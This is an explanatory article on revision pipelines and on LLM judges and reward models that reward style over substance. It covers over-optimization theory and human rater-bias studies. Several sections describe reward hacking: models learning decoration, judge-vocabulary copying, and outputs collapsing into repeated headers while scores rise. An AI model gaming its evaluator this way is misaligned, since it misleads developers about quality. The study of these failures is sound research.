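# Revision pipelines and the stylistic preferences of automated judges

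## How revision pipelines use automated judges

In a revision pipeline, a language model rewrites draft answers, and developers either show the rewrites to users or train a model on them. This spares people most of the work of writing example answers by hand. Many pipelines also use a language model as a judge, which comments on a draft, picks the better of two versions or scores the finished system. It is an open question what the trained model learns. The rewrites may be more accurate and useful than the drafts, or they may just have more headings, more words and a more confident tone. A judge that rewards those features would score the rewrites highly in either case.

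Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. To generate an answer, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make billions or trillions of tokens of existing text more probable. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a much smaller set of examples, often tens or hundreds of thousands, each pairing an instruction with the answer that developers want. It raises the probability of the tokens in that answer, whether they form a correct date or a bold heading, and does not identify which of them made the answer worth copying.

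An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt to evaluate answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer at a time, which requires fewer judgments when there are many systems to compare but can miss small differences. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that the two formats can disagree, since a judge may give answer A five points and answer B four, yet not choose A when it sees them side by side. In either format, developers can give the judge a correct answer to check against. A reference-free judge has no such answer and relies on the question, the answers it is judging and what it learned in training.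 Judges have to work this way for most open-ended requests, because nobody has written a correct answer.

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, based on training data in which raters chose between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the usual method. Raters repeatedly choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers then take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number $r$, the reward, and train it to fit those choices. This training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, and a reward 2 points higher gives 88 percent. Because only the difference between rewards matters, the data can show that one answer was preferred to another, but not that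 either was good. If an LLM judge made the choices, the reward model learns that judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

### From draft to training data

The simplest revision loop involves no training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model for every step, with three prompts. The first asks for a draft. The second gives the model that draft and asks for feedback, with a few worked examples of useful feedback, which points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. The third asks for a rewrite and includes all earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. In one case, the draft was a program that summed the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model criticized the program as slow and suggested the formula N(N+1)/2, which it then used in the rewrite. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four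 in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, and the user gets the last version.

Anthropic had already used a similar loop to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. For instance, when asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, the assistant named an app. The researchers then prompted the same model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and prompted it again to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the rewrite, the assistant called the intrusion an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers had written 16 principles, each a differently worded pair of critique and rewrite instructions, and the procedure drew one at random at every step. Four rounds on each of 182,831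 prompts produced more than 730,000 revisions. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on revisions from all four rounds, without a judge to select among them, and mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful assistant to keep the new model helpful. In a later stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and those choices helped train a reward model for further training.

Later designs often add a selection step between rewriting and training. In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a model writes feedback on an answer, rewrites the answer, and then compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it picks the rewrite, it repeats the process on that version, for up to ten rounds. Otherwise, the process stops. The researchers fine-tune on the last answer in the chain.

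Selection can rely on a correctness or consistency check instead of a judge's opinion. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) adds a revised response to the training set only if a verifier accepts it as correct. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) rewrites expert answers, but trains on the original if the rewrite fails a check of consistency with the task. Both designs need tasks that allow such a check, which excludes much of what people ask assistants for.

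The simplest method, which Anthropic used, is to train on the rewrite alone. The alternative is to keep both versions as a preference pair, with the draft marked as rejected and the rewrite as preferred. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) build their data this way in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The model in training writes the draft, and a stronger model lightly revises it, under instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement. They label the revision as preferred without comparing the two versions.

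Developers commonly train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to skip the separate reward model. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log g(y_w) - \log g(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole answer $y$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training began, so the ratio $g(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since then. The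 constant $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to the reference, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the rewrite by 5 and lowers that of the draft by 5, the term inside the average becomes $\log\sigma(1)$ and the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can also fall while both answers become less probable, provided that the draft's log-probability falls more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn of this danger in practice and of another that bears more directly on style. The model can learn only from the differences between the two answers in a pair, and if there are several, nothing in the loss distinguishes the one that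 earned the preference from the others.

### Surface features and substance

Answers can differ in surface features and in substance. A surface feature, such as bold text, padding or tone, can change while the claims and reasoning stay the same. Substance is what the answer claims, whether those claims are true, and whether the answer does what the user asked.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a €50 coat returns to its old price if a shop raises the price by 20 percent and later cuts it by 20 percent. The draft wrongly answers, "Yes, I think the two changes cancel, so it costs €50 again." The increase brings the price to €60, and the cut takes off 20 percent of that, or €12, so the coat ends up at €48.

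One rewrite reads, "No, it ends at €48, because the cut applies to the higher price of €60." It is about as long as the draft and just as plain. Another rewrite has the heading "Understanding Percentage Changes", restates the question, puts "the two changes cancel exactly" in bold and concludes that the coat will without any doubt cost €50. A ground-truth check, a measure of quality that does not depend on the judge, compares each answer with the correct price of €48, so it passes the short rewrite and fails the decorated one. A reference-free judge has to calculate the price itself. If it doesn't, or gets the price wrong, the decorated version may well look more thorough.

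These categories sometimes overlap. Extra length is a surface feature if it comes from padding, but not if it comes from added facts. Dropping "I think" changes the tone, but it also removes a justified warning if the writer had reason to doubt the claim. Real rewrites also mix the two kinds of change. In the example that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Training on that pair pushes a model toward both kinds of change.

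### Critic, selector and examiner

An automated judge can serve as a critic, selector or final examiner in a pipeline, and a preference for decoration has a different effect in each role. A critic writes the feedback that guides the rewrite. If it misses an error, such as the wrong price for a coat, and its feedback calls the answer too brief, the reviser will lengthen the answer without correcting it. A selector decides which texts go into training, or supplies the reward that training maximizes, so training builds any bad preference into the new model's parameters. A final examiner doesn't change any parameters, but developers use its scores to decide whether the method worked.

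| Pipeline | Critic | Selector | Final examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, critique-and-revise stage | the assistant that wrote the draft | none | human crowdworkers |
| Madaan and colleagues | the model that wrote the draft | none | task scores, blind human comparisons, GPT-4 |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | none; a stronger model revises directly | none | benchmark accuracy and an LLM-judged win rate |
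| Cayir and colleagues | the reviser | the reviser | mostly GPT-4 |

More recent pipelines give related models more of the work. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026), moves revision into pre-training. A finished model rewrites the next 128 tokens of a training document. A judge, which can be the same finished model, then scores the original passage, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts. DPO trains the new model to prefer the highest-scoring version over the lowest. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which builds on Anthropic's method, uses one Claude model to write the training questions and another to supply the reward by checking answers against a written constitution. An open model from OpenAI writes the answers for the fine-tuning stage in between.

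Related models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a critic, a selector and an examiner each miss the error about the coat one time in ten. The error gets past all three once in a thousand times if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they always miss the same cases. Developers can't tell from the final mark that this has happened.

The measured errors of current models are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, on 400 answer pairs with trusted labels. Each judge was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' formula, $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$ for $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$,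 three such judges provide about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent ones. Pairing a frontier judge with a smaller open model lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were far less accurate.

It is less clear whether choosing a judge from another company helps. Hossain and colleagues found that models' errors were correlated almost equally between companies and within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found more overlap among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In both studies, more accurate models shared more of their errors, so a more accurate judge is not necessarily more independent.

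Models can also share stylistic preferences, and training can pass them on. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Preference Leakage* how a student model picks up the style, format and wording of the model that wrote its training data, and a related judge then scores the student higher for them. They count a judge as related if it is the same model that wrote the data, if one of the two descends from the other, or if both belong to the same family. They fine-tuned small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3 and had the same three models judge the results. In four of six pairings, the judges clearly favored their own students. The two pairings of GPT-4o with Llama showed almost no such preference.

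A biased judge can be corrected with labels that the judge did not produce. Tan and colleagues noticed that their untrained judge tended to favor passages that felt complete over passages that fit the context. They corrected this by training the judge on pairs in which another model had deliberately made one passage worse, so the better passage was known in advance.

### Telling the hypotheses apart

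Training on rewrites might improve the substance of a model's answers, teach it surface features, or do both. A higher score from the judge is consistent with all three. A ground-truth check alone is not enough either, because a model can become more accurate and start using more headings in the same training run. The judge and the check therefore both have to score the same answers from before and after training.

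If training taught the model only style, the judge's score rises while the share of correct answers stays the same. If the score rises while that share falls, the pipeline has made the model worse by the standard that matters, which is a form of reward hacking. If both rise, it helps to look at the questions on which correctness did not change, where the model was right both before and after training or wrong both times. If training improved only substance, the judge should show little preference for the new answers to those questions. If it still prefers them by a wide margin, it is rewarding something other than correctness.

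Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one to study judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They asked models each question twice, once with multiple-choice options and an answer key, and once as an open question marked by a reference-free judge. A judge from the Qwen family passed 71 percent of the open answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model. The ranking was reversed on the multiple-choice version, where the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the key and the judge marked different sets of answers, and a model can do better in one format than in the other.

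Scoring the same outputs twice removes that doubt, but an answer key still covers only part of substance. An answer of "€48" passes whether its explanation is clear or muddled, and a judge that prefers the clear explanation is responding to a real difference in quality. Blind ratings by experts can catch some of what the key misses, though human raters may also be biased toward headings.

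## What theory predicts when a judge's score is optimized

### A judge that overrates style

A small mathematical model shows how much of a gain in the judge's score is likely to be a gain in substance. Suppose a reviser writes many versions of an answer, and the judge gives each version the score

$$J = S + bT.$$

Here $S$ is substance, $T$ is style (for example, the number of headings and extra words), and $b$ is the weight the judge wrongly gives to style. For now, assume that style is worth nothing to the reader. Let $S$ and $T$ vary independently from version to version, each normally distributed around zero, the value for the average version.

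For normal variables like these, the best prediction of $S$ from $J$ is a straight line through zero, with a slope equal to the covariance of $S$ and $J$ divided by the variance of $J$. Because style is independent of substance, the covariance is just $\mathrm{var}(S)$. The variance of $J$ is $\mathrm{var}(S) + b^2\,\mathrm{var}(T)$. The expected substance of a version with score $J$ is therefore

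$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid J] = J \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(S)}{\mathrm{var}(S) + b^2\,\mathrm{var}(T)}.$$

If $b = 0.5$ and the standard deviation is 1 for substance and 2 for style, style adds $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ to the variance of the score. Substance adds the same amount, so half of any gain in score is substance, and a version that scores 2 has an expected substance of 1. If the reviser seldom corrects anything and the standard deviation of substance is only 0.5, the fraction drops to $0.25/1.25$, or one fifth, and a version that scores 2 has an expected substance of 0.4. The judge is the same in both cases, but the second reviser's versions differ less in substance. If a reviser can't work out the price of the coat, every version is equally wrong and the judge can select only on style.

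Expected substance still rises with the score in both cases. The best of 16 normally distributed scores lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. When substance has a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 16 versions raises expected substance by 1.77 points with a perfect judge and by 1.25 with the biased judge. With the weaker reviser, the gains are 0.88 and 0.39. Selection by a biased judge can thus make answers both better and more decorated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same fraction for a reward with independent noise added, and point out that normally distributed noise can never make quality fall as the score rises.

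### How quality can fall

Whether a judge's errors cause harm depends on how they relate to the answers that optimization favors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same number of points to every answer. All its scores are wrong, but the errors are harmless because it still ranks the answers correctly.

Style and substance may compete, for instance when an answer has a word limit and padding displaces facts. Their covariance is then negative, and the numerator of the fraction becomes $\mathrm{var}(S) + b\,\mathrm{cov}(S,T)$. For the weaker reviser, the numerator is negative when the correlation between style and substance is below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.8, each extra point of score comes with a loss of a third of a point of substance. For the stronger reviser, substance still rises with the score at any correlation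 above −1.

Measured and unmeasured duties can also compete for a worker's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. If schools pay teachers by test results, for example, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a reward for the measurable part of the job. But some effort aimed at a score also improves the attribute the evaluator cares about. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) separates this effort from effort that improves only the measured feature, and works out when a scoring rule can encourage the useful kind.

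Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' argument to language models, which have limited computation for each answer. They note that formatting takes little computation, while factual accuracy takes a lot. In an invented example, a model has 25 units of effort to divide between substance and style, with diminishing returns on each. Putting $s$ units into substance gives $S = 3\sqrt{s}$, and putting $t$ units into style gives $T = 8\sqrt{t}$. With $b = 0.5$ again, a model that puts everything into substance has $S = 15$ and a score of 15. The highest possible score is 25, which the model reaches by putting 9 units into substance and 16 into style, giving $S = 9$. Training that moves the model from the first allocation to the second raises its score by 10 points and lowers its substance by 6.

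The result is different for a model that starts with 4 units of effort each on substance and style and leaves 17 unused. It starts with $S = 6$ and a score of 14, so training it to the highest score improves substance by 3 points. If training always changes effort in the direction that raises the score fastest, substance rises to about 10.2 while there is spare effort, then falls to 9 as the model moves effort from substance to style. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern geometrically, with true reward rising at first and possibly falling once optimization reaches the boundary of what is possible.

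Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug". They prove that a model puts less than the ideal effort into the parts of quality that its evaluation does not cover. They do not compare the trained model with the model before training. In the example, a model that ends training with 9 points of substance falls short of the ideal 15 whether it started at 15 or at 6.

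*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a real case in which style was the easier way to raise a score. An automated optimizer repeatedly revised a system's instructions to increase its scores from an LLM judge, and copying the judge's vocabulary worked. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but according to Wahi, its precision in identifying defects did not change.

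Quality can also fall because a longer search finds answers that the judge scores far too high. In the earlier example of the stronger reviser with independent style and substance, one version in 1,000 might contain a phrase for which the judge gives 10 points, whatever else the answer contains. The more versions the judge scores, the more likely it is to pick one with that phrase.

| Versions to choose from | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Expected score of the winner | Expected substance of the winner |
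|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The effect of optimizing a judge's score depends on the tails of its error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with normally distributed errors, a measure loses its correlation with the goal only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If large errors are much more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, stricter selection eventually does harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such errors, selecting for ever higher scores brings quality back to where it started. With light-tailed errors, quality keeps improving as long as it has no upper limit.

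Both results assume that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they doubt that independence holds in practice. Without independence, optimization can push the goal below its starting value, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which it falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and classifies outcomes by whether the goal approaches its maximum, stays below it or sinks to its minimum as the measure rises.

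### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave them.

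They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the system draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's parameters so that its answers score higher. The researchers measured the strength of optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the optimized model and the original give to the optimized model's answers. Starting from zero, the gold score $R$ followed

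$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

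Independent noise can't make the curve turn downward, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

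*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows the same kind of curve in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline in quality.

In an experiment closer to today's pipelines, *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72 percent. On science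 questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Scores fell first on criteria that demanded specific content, and answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. But they acknowledge that the stronger judge is still a language model, whose errors may change as the answers change. Gao and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit, because the gold model may misjudge what people want.

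Later work also shows that quality does not always rise before it falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possibilities for methods such as best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general because the curve can turn more than once if quality goes up and down repeatedly as the judge's score increases. The four patterns do cover cases in which quality changes direction at most once.

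*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy on an 84-question test fell from 50 to 33 percent between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its reward rose. Its KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01. Wahi derives an upper limit on the gap between the judge's score and the truth at a given distance from the original model, but training can do damage even at a short distance.

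The amount of preference data also limits what optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more divergence than the data can support brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the best results closely, though plain $\log M$ did nearly as well. Under the square-root rule, that 500-fold increase in data raises the possible gain by only about 40 percent.

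### Irrelevant and missing criteria

Educational testing has names for the two ways a judge's score can go wrong. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) calls them construct-irrelevant variance and construct under-representation. A construct is the quality that testers want to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something else, such as reading difficulty in a test of subject knowledge. It corresponds to the term $bT$ in the linear model. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as when a judge never checks the arithmetic in an answer.

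A judge can have both faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. If developers stopped a judge from rewarding headings, $b$ would be zero, but a judge that never checks arithmetic would still give no credit for a correct price. Training would then not reward better arithmetic, and limited effort might go to whatever the judge does check instead.

Messick also warned that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wanted schools to develop.

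### Whether style is part of quality

The linear model has the same difficulty because it gives style no value. Good organization does help readers, and a heading can help them find what they need. If style deserves a weight of $c$, the judge's error is only $(b - c)T$, and a judge with $b = c$ has no bias to correct. Some of a judge's apparent preference for decoration may therefore be justified.

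Length is the hardest feature to classify. One test is to delete the extra words and see whether the reader loses a claim, a reason or a step. In the coat example, deleting the reason for the lower price would fail this test, but deleting the restated question would not. Some cases depend on the reader. In the restaurant example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the rewrite adds that three out of five restaurants is 60 percent. Most readers would learn nothing new from the percentage, but it could help someone comparing several tables.

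A correction for length has to separate length that comes from content from length that comes from padding. Suppose length is the sum of content $C$ and padding $P$, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 3. Substance equals $C$, and the judge adds half a point for every unit of length, so the score is $C + 0.5(C + P)$. Its correlation with substance is 0.87. Removing everything in the score that length can predict leaves $0.75C - 0.25P$, whose correlation with substance is also 0.87. The correction replaces a bias toward padded answers with a bias toward terse ones. The corrected score is still a better training target, because padding now lowers it, but it ranks existing answers no more accurately.

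Subtracting only the undeserved half point per unit of length would leave $C$. To find that half point, developers need to know how much better the longer answers really are, which they can't learn from the judge's scores. Length-controlled scoring, which adjusts a judge's preferences to account for differences in length, has the same problem.

The value of style also depends on whether the answer is right. A clear layout helps a reader use a correct price, but a clear layout or a confident tone may make a wrong price more convincing. A judge that gives right and wrong answers the same bonus for clarity or confidence is therefore mistaken, even if both traits are part of quality. This answers part of the objection, but developers must still decide how much good presentation is worth when the answer is correct.

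### What has to be measured

The prediction depends heavily on $b$ and the two variances, which can't be derived from theory. With standard deviations of 0.5 for substance and 2 for style, substance makes up 86 percent of the gain in score if $b$ is 0.1, but only 6 percent if $b$ is 1. Researchers can estimate $b$ by changing an answer's style while keeping its claims fixed and measuring how far the score moves. Estimating how much substance varies requires checking many rewrites of the same drafts against ground truth. The results may differ from task to task even with the same judge and reviser. For example, a reviser that can run code may fix many programming errors but hardly any mistakes in medical advice.

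## Experiments on bias in human raters

Researchers were measuring how much presentation sways people who rate cadets, essays and lectures long before language models existed. In the most useful experiments, they varied the style and kept the content fixed, as estimating $b$ requires. The results are directly relevant to automated judges because many of these judges learn from human ratings.

### Kinds of rater error

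In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the ratings of separate qualities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. In ratings by eight judges, flying ability had an average correlation of 0.67 with general ability as an officer. It is hard to believe that intelligence and physique are really that closely related, which suggests a halo effect. The correlations alone don't prove one, since clever cadets may really have made better leaders.

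*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers halo and several other rater errors. A severe rater gives everyone low marks. A rater with central tendency stays near the middle of the scale, so strong and weak essays get similar marks. Other raters mark at random, or are severe only with certain people or tasks. A rater may also give credit for something that is not on the scale, such as neat handwriting.

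In the linear model, severity subtracts a constant from every score, central tendency shrinks the differences between scores, and the term $bT$ represents a rater's response to an irrelevant feature. Severity does no harm if one person marks everything, but is unfair when different raters mark different essays. An irrelevant feature can change the ranking even with a single rater.

### Disagreement among essay readers

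Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social and natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers wanted to see how people grade when nobody controls their standards. No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94 percent received at least seven of the nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

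More than half the variation in grades was random or came from individual readers' personal preferences. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit, plus five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. Torgerson and Green (1950) also found broad agreement among the 20 readers in their smaller study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, but they thought the three weak schools they found might be due to chance.

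Adding readers helps a great deal with this kind of disagreement. If any two readers correlate at 0.31, a standard formula from test theory (Spearman-Brown) predicts that the average grade from $k$ readers will correlate with the average from another $k$ similar readers at

$$\frac{0.31\,k}{1 + 0.31\,(k-1)}.$$

The formula gives a reliability of 0.69 for panels of five readers and 0.82 for panels of ten. Averaging the scores largely cancels out random errors and personal tastes, but not a preference that all the readers share, which also raises the correlation between their scores. If every reader gave extra credit for long papers, for example, the calculated reliability would go up.

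### Expressive lectures with little content

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested whether a good performance could make up for an empty lecture. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes how a distinguished-looking actor with an invented biography spoke as "Dr. Fox" on mathematical game theory in physician education. The three audiences totaled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators. They heard an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. On the questionnaire, they found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realized it was nonsense.

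The researchers' data could not support their conclusion that students can feel they have learned when they have not. Ware himself and a new co-author pointed out in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) that nobody had tested the listeners or asked them how much they had learned. The original study also had no sound lecture for comparison.

Ware and Williams filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures had 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and the actor gave one flat version and one expressive version at each level, with more enthusiasm, humor and warmth in the expressive one. Each of 207 students saw one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

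| Delivery | Teaching points | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the lecture with the most content well above the other two. When it was expressive, their ratings of the three lectures did not differ significantly, although their test scores did. Williams and Ware again found in a 1976 follow-up that ratings of highly expressive lectures did not reflect their content. Knight (1977) summarizes the follow-up in *The Dr. Fox Effect*.

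But students who saw an expressive lecture also did better on the test at every level of content. Ware and Williams treat the comparison between an expressive lecture covering 4 points and a flat one covering 26 as the extreme test of ratings. Students rated the two about equally, but the two groups also had the same average test score, so by that measure their ratings were fair. Ware and Williams could not tell whether the expressive lectures taught more or just made students try harder on the test. More recently, *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements* (Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, 2025) found in three experiments with 1,465 participants that expressive teaching raised both ratings and achievement.

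The original claim about an illusion of learning fared worse. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the 1973 film to several groups of students and added a new question, whether they had learned anything. Almost all said no, though they still rated the lecture favorably. They had noticed the missing substance, but the original questionnaire gave them no way to report it. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that the ratings stayed favorable when Peer and Babad dropped the introduction of Dr. Fox as a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the habit of agreeing with any statement, or tried a class that had studied game theory.

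### Handwriting, print and difficult prose

Written work gives researchers better control because they can present identical words in different ways. In *It Is More Than Just the Message*, Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) reviewed studies of how handwriting, spelling, grammar and word processing affect essay scores. Legibility of handwriting had the largest effect, with neat papers scoring higher than messy ones regardless of content.

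*Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores* (Powers and Farnum, 1997) found, as earlier studies had, that handwritten essays scored slightly higher than word-processed ones. Perhaps print makes mistakes easier to see, or makes the same essay look shorter. Showing essays on a screen instead of paper made no difference. A preference for polish therefore isn't always a preference for whatever looks most professional, and the direction of a bias has to be found by experiment. Russell and Tao (2004) used a suitable design for this in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, having raters score the same responses in four formats.

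Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers with shorter sentences and simpler words, trying not to alter the content. For two of them, he also wrote a harder-to-read version. Thirty-two management professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence of the research on a seven-point scale. The easy versions averaged about 3.3 and the originals 4.1.

Armstrong took this as modest support for the idea that obscure writing impresses academics, but the evidence is weaker than that because the professors rated both harder versions slightly below the originals. They may have preferred the usual style of a journal, or the original authors may have written better than Armstrong did. Four passages and 32 raters are too few to tell which.

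Length is harder to isolate than handwriting or print, because shortening an essay usually removes content too.

### Adjusting for a severe rater

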